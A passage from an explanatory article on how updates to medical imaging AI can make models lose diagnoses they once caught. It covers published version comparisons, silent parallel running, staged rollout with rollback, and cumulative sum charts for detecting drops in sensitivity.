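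One objection is that this holds software to a higher standard than people. Senior colleagues change their minds too, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, that small updates can alter a model's behaviour far more than a little new knowledge alters a person's, and that one model may influence millions of decisions. The last reason seems the strongest for forgetting, because an update can remove the ability to detect a disease at every hospital that installs it, whereas a radiologist who loses that ability affects one hospital.

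The obvious remedies are all incomplete. Most explanation tools, such as heat maps, describe only how the current version reached its answer. A tool that compared versions would still only approximate how each did so. Developers could issue an update card listing what has changed, but Hatherley doubts that general figures would help a doctor with a particular patient. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) add that announcing every change would overload users, and propose announcing only those whose importance to the user passes a threshold.

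A doctor doesn't need the explanation for a lost diagnosis. A card stating that sensitivity to squamous cell carcinoma has dropped from 90% to 72% would be enough to make a dermatologist look harder at those lesions. But the maker can only list losses it has found, and if it had found one that large, it should not have released the update.

### What has happened with commercial updates

The closest published example of a correction that fixed one thing and damaged another is an update to software that measures calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans. Carey reports in *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* that researchers in Cleveland ran versions 1.3 and 1.4 of the FDA-cleared program on the same 110 scans. The update was meant to improve stent detection, among other things, and the new version found eight of the 10 stents, while the old one had found none. But in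 patients without stents, the average calcium score dropped from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients moved from moderate to minimal calcium and one from severe to minimal, which could lead a doctor to underestimate their risk of heart disease. Radiologists preferred the old version's result in 58.2% of cases. The developer had also changed how the program outlines calcium, so forgetting may not be the cause.

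Successive versions of the Celsus mammography program in Moscow mostly improved, but sensitivity fell from 0.92 in version 0.17.0 to 0.85 in version 0.18.0 on a test set of 100 examinations, half of them abnormal. Specificity rose from 0.78 to 0.93, so much of the change may be due to a shift in threshold, although the AUC also fell from 0.94 to 0.91. With 50 abnormal cases, the loss in sensitivity amounts to three or four women and may be chance. Vasilev and colleagues mainly compare the first version with the last, where sensitivity rose from 0.62 to 0.85, and that comparison does not show the drop. Moscow's public health insurance adopted version 0.18.0.

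Other updates have brought consistent gains. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested new versions of two tuberculosis programs on 12,890 X-rays. The AUC rose from 0.823 to 0.903 for one and from 0.872 to 0.906 for the other, and both improved in every group of patients by age, sex, history of tuberculosis and source of referral.

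Recall records are of little help in finding forgotten diagnoses. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 recalls of 40 AI devices, 85 of them for software problems, such as scans that went missing or went to several patients. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* describes a larger analysis that found 182 recall events among 950 devices, most of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Some of those errors could be forgotten diagnoses, but the categories don't separate errors introduced by an update from errors present from the start.

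There is no known documented case of a patient harmed because an update made an imaging model forget a diagnosis. This is weak evidence of safety, because few makers have reported retraining a device, and a missed cancer looks the same whether the model forgot how to find it or never could. To tell the difference, someone would have to run the previous version of the model on the same image, and hospitals seldom have that version. Codlin and colleagues note that, in tuberculosis screening, only users' own investigations have revealed the changes that affected accuracy.

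### Running the new version silently

The best chance to catch a lost diagnosis in real patients is before anybody relies on the new version. The maker installs it beside the old one at working clinics, where both versions analyze every image but clinicians see only the old version's results. Specialists then review the cases on which the two disagree.

This works well for detecting forgetting. When the new version misses a diseased patient whom the old one flags, clinicians still see the old version's flag and investigate, so routine care reveals the true diagnosis. Once the new version has replaced the old, the same patient gets no flag and perhaps no further test, so no one may ever discover the miss.

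A service that reads 200 images a day, or 6,000 a month, will see 30 diseased patients a month if 0.5% of patients have the disease. If the old version finds 90% of them and the new one finds 60%, the old version will correctly flag at least nine patients a month whom the new one misses. Ten days of silent running should turn up about three of these patients, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a disease ten times rarer, reaching the same 95% chance takes more than three months.

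The reviewers will also see many healthy patients whom the new version has rightly stopped flagging, so their workload depends on how often the versions disagree. At 2% disagreement, they would review 120 cases a month. A silent run also can't show how clinicians will behave once they see the new version's answers, a limit that the workers in the guessing game illustrate.

### Releasing in stages, with a way back

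A maker can limit the harm from faults the silent run missed by releasing the new version to a few sites first. But a tenth of the sites see roughly a tenth of the diseased patients, so a lost diagnosis takes ten times as long to detect. The first stage is therefore good for finding obvious faults, such as images that the software can't open or a jump in the number of patients it flags. For example, a clinic that ran Lunit's new tuberculosis software at the old threshold would notice the extra laboratory tests within days.

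During each stage, the old version can keep running in the background while the new one is in use. If the old version flags a patient whom the new one clears, a clinician looks at the image. The clinic also gets the old version's false alarms, so few clinics would want to do this for long, and Codlin and colleagues think tuberculosis programmes are unlikely to run two versions in parallel. A maker who wants this protection would have to include it in the update.

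The old version has to stay ready to restore, along with its threshold and the program that prepares the images. Restoring it brings back the errors that prompted the correction. If the maker of the skin classifier restored the old version, dermatologists would again have to read every image from the new dermatoscope. The maker would also have to tell users, who may have begun to adjust to the new version.

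The maker should write down in advance what will trigger a return to the earlier version and who can order it, because after release there will be pressure to explain away each bad case, and almost any single miss has an explanation. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend that hospitals set up their own teams to monitor AI and suspend it if necessary, because a vendor who checks its own product has a conflict of interest. But each hospital sees only its own patients, so for a rare disease the counts from many hospitals must be combined. Feng and colleagues suggest that existing national systems for tracking the safety of medical products could do this.

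An alarm doesn't prove that the model update caused the problem. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports on models that diagnose breast lesions from ultrasound measurements of stiffness. A change in the scanner's software alone lowered one model's AUC from 0.894 to 0.847 and raised another's from 0.902 to 0.941. Before restoring the old version of a model, the maker should run it on the newly missed images. If it misses them too, restoring it won't help.

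### How long a loss stays hidden

In the service with 30 diseased patients a month, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% raises the number of misses from three to 12. If the model also flags 10% of healthy patients, the total number flagged each month drops only from about 624 to 615, which is well within normal variation. Sensitivity is measured only on diseased patients, so the time needed to detect the fall depends on how many of them there are.

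Feng, Phillips and colleagues describe a tool from factory quality control that suits this, the cumulative sum chart. In a simple version, the count starts at zero. Each diseased patient the model misses adds 3 points, each one it finds subtracts 1, and the count never goes below zero. An alarm sounds at 12. At 90% sensitivity the count tends to fall, by an average of 0.6 points per patient (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1). At 60% it rises by 0.6. The average time to an alarm works out as follows, if every true diagnosis is known at once:

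| Sensitivity after the update | Diseased patients before an alarm | At 0.5% prevalence | At 0.05% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 18 days | 6 months |
| 80% | 125 | 4 months | 3½ years |
| 87% | 751 | 2 years | 21 years |
| 90% (no loss, so a false alarm) | 2,505 | 7 years | 70 years |

At 0.05% prevalence there are three diseased patients a month. Even at 60% sensitivity, the model would miss at most one of them in about two months out of three, so nobody looking at the monthly figures would see anything odd. Because false alarms are so infrequent for a rare disease, the maker can use a more sensitive chart. With the alarm set at 6 points, two misses in a row are enough to trigger it. The chart would then detect the fall to 60% in two and a half months on average, but would also raise a false alarm every two and a half years. That is reasonable for a dangerous diagnosis, because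 a false alarm only leads to an investigation.

The delay until the true diagnosis is known adds to all these times. It is short when a radiologist reads every image anyway, though the radiologist's report reveals only the misses that the radiologist didn't also make. It is long in breast screening, where Larsen and colleagues counted cancers that surfaced up to 24 months after a normal mammogram. If each missed case in the service above came to light a year later, the alarm would sound after about 12½ months instead of 18 days, and by then the new version would have missed about 110 more patients than the old one would have.

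The delay can also make a bad update look good. Patients whom the model flags get a biopsy within weeks, while those it misses are diagnosed much later, so nearly all the early results are successes. To avoid this, the maker should enter patients on the chart by the date of the image and wait until each month's results are reasonably complete. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest tracking a substitute measure that is available sooner in the meantime. For an image classifier, that could be agreement with the radiologist's report.

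In autonomous screening, the true diagnosis of patients the model clears may never be known, because they don't get tested. Checking a random sample of images finds few missed cases when the disease is rare. Experts in Moscow reviewed 20 mammography examinations a month at first and later 80. In a service with 0.5% prevalence, a random sample of 80 examinations a month would include about two diseased patients every five months. If the model had 60% sensitivity, reviewers would find a miss about once every six months.

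### What has to be caught before release

Monitoring can catch a large drop in the model's ability to detect a common disease if someone confirms the diagnosis within weeks. It can also catch a shift in the scores that changes how many patients the model flags. For a rare disease, a large drop may show within months if many hospitals pool their cases. For a disease that takes years to surface, monitoring will reveal the drop too late to help most of the affected patients.

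Small losses need to be ruled out before release, whatever the disease. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 87%, the first chart takes 751 diseased patients to signal it, and by then the model has missed about 22 people whom the old version would have found. The paired test described earlier needs about 275 cases for a good chance of ruling out a loss of that size, and no patient's care depends on the result.
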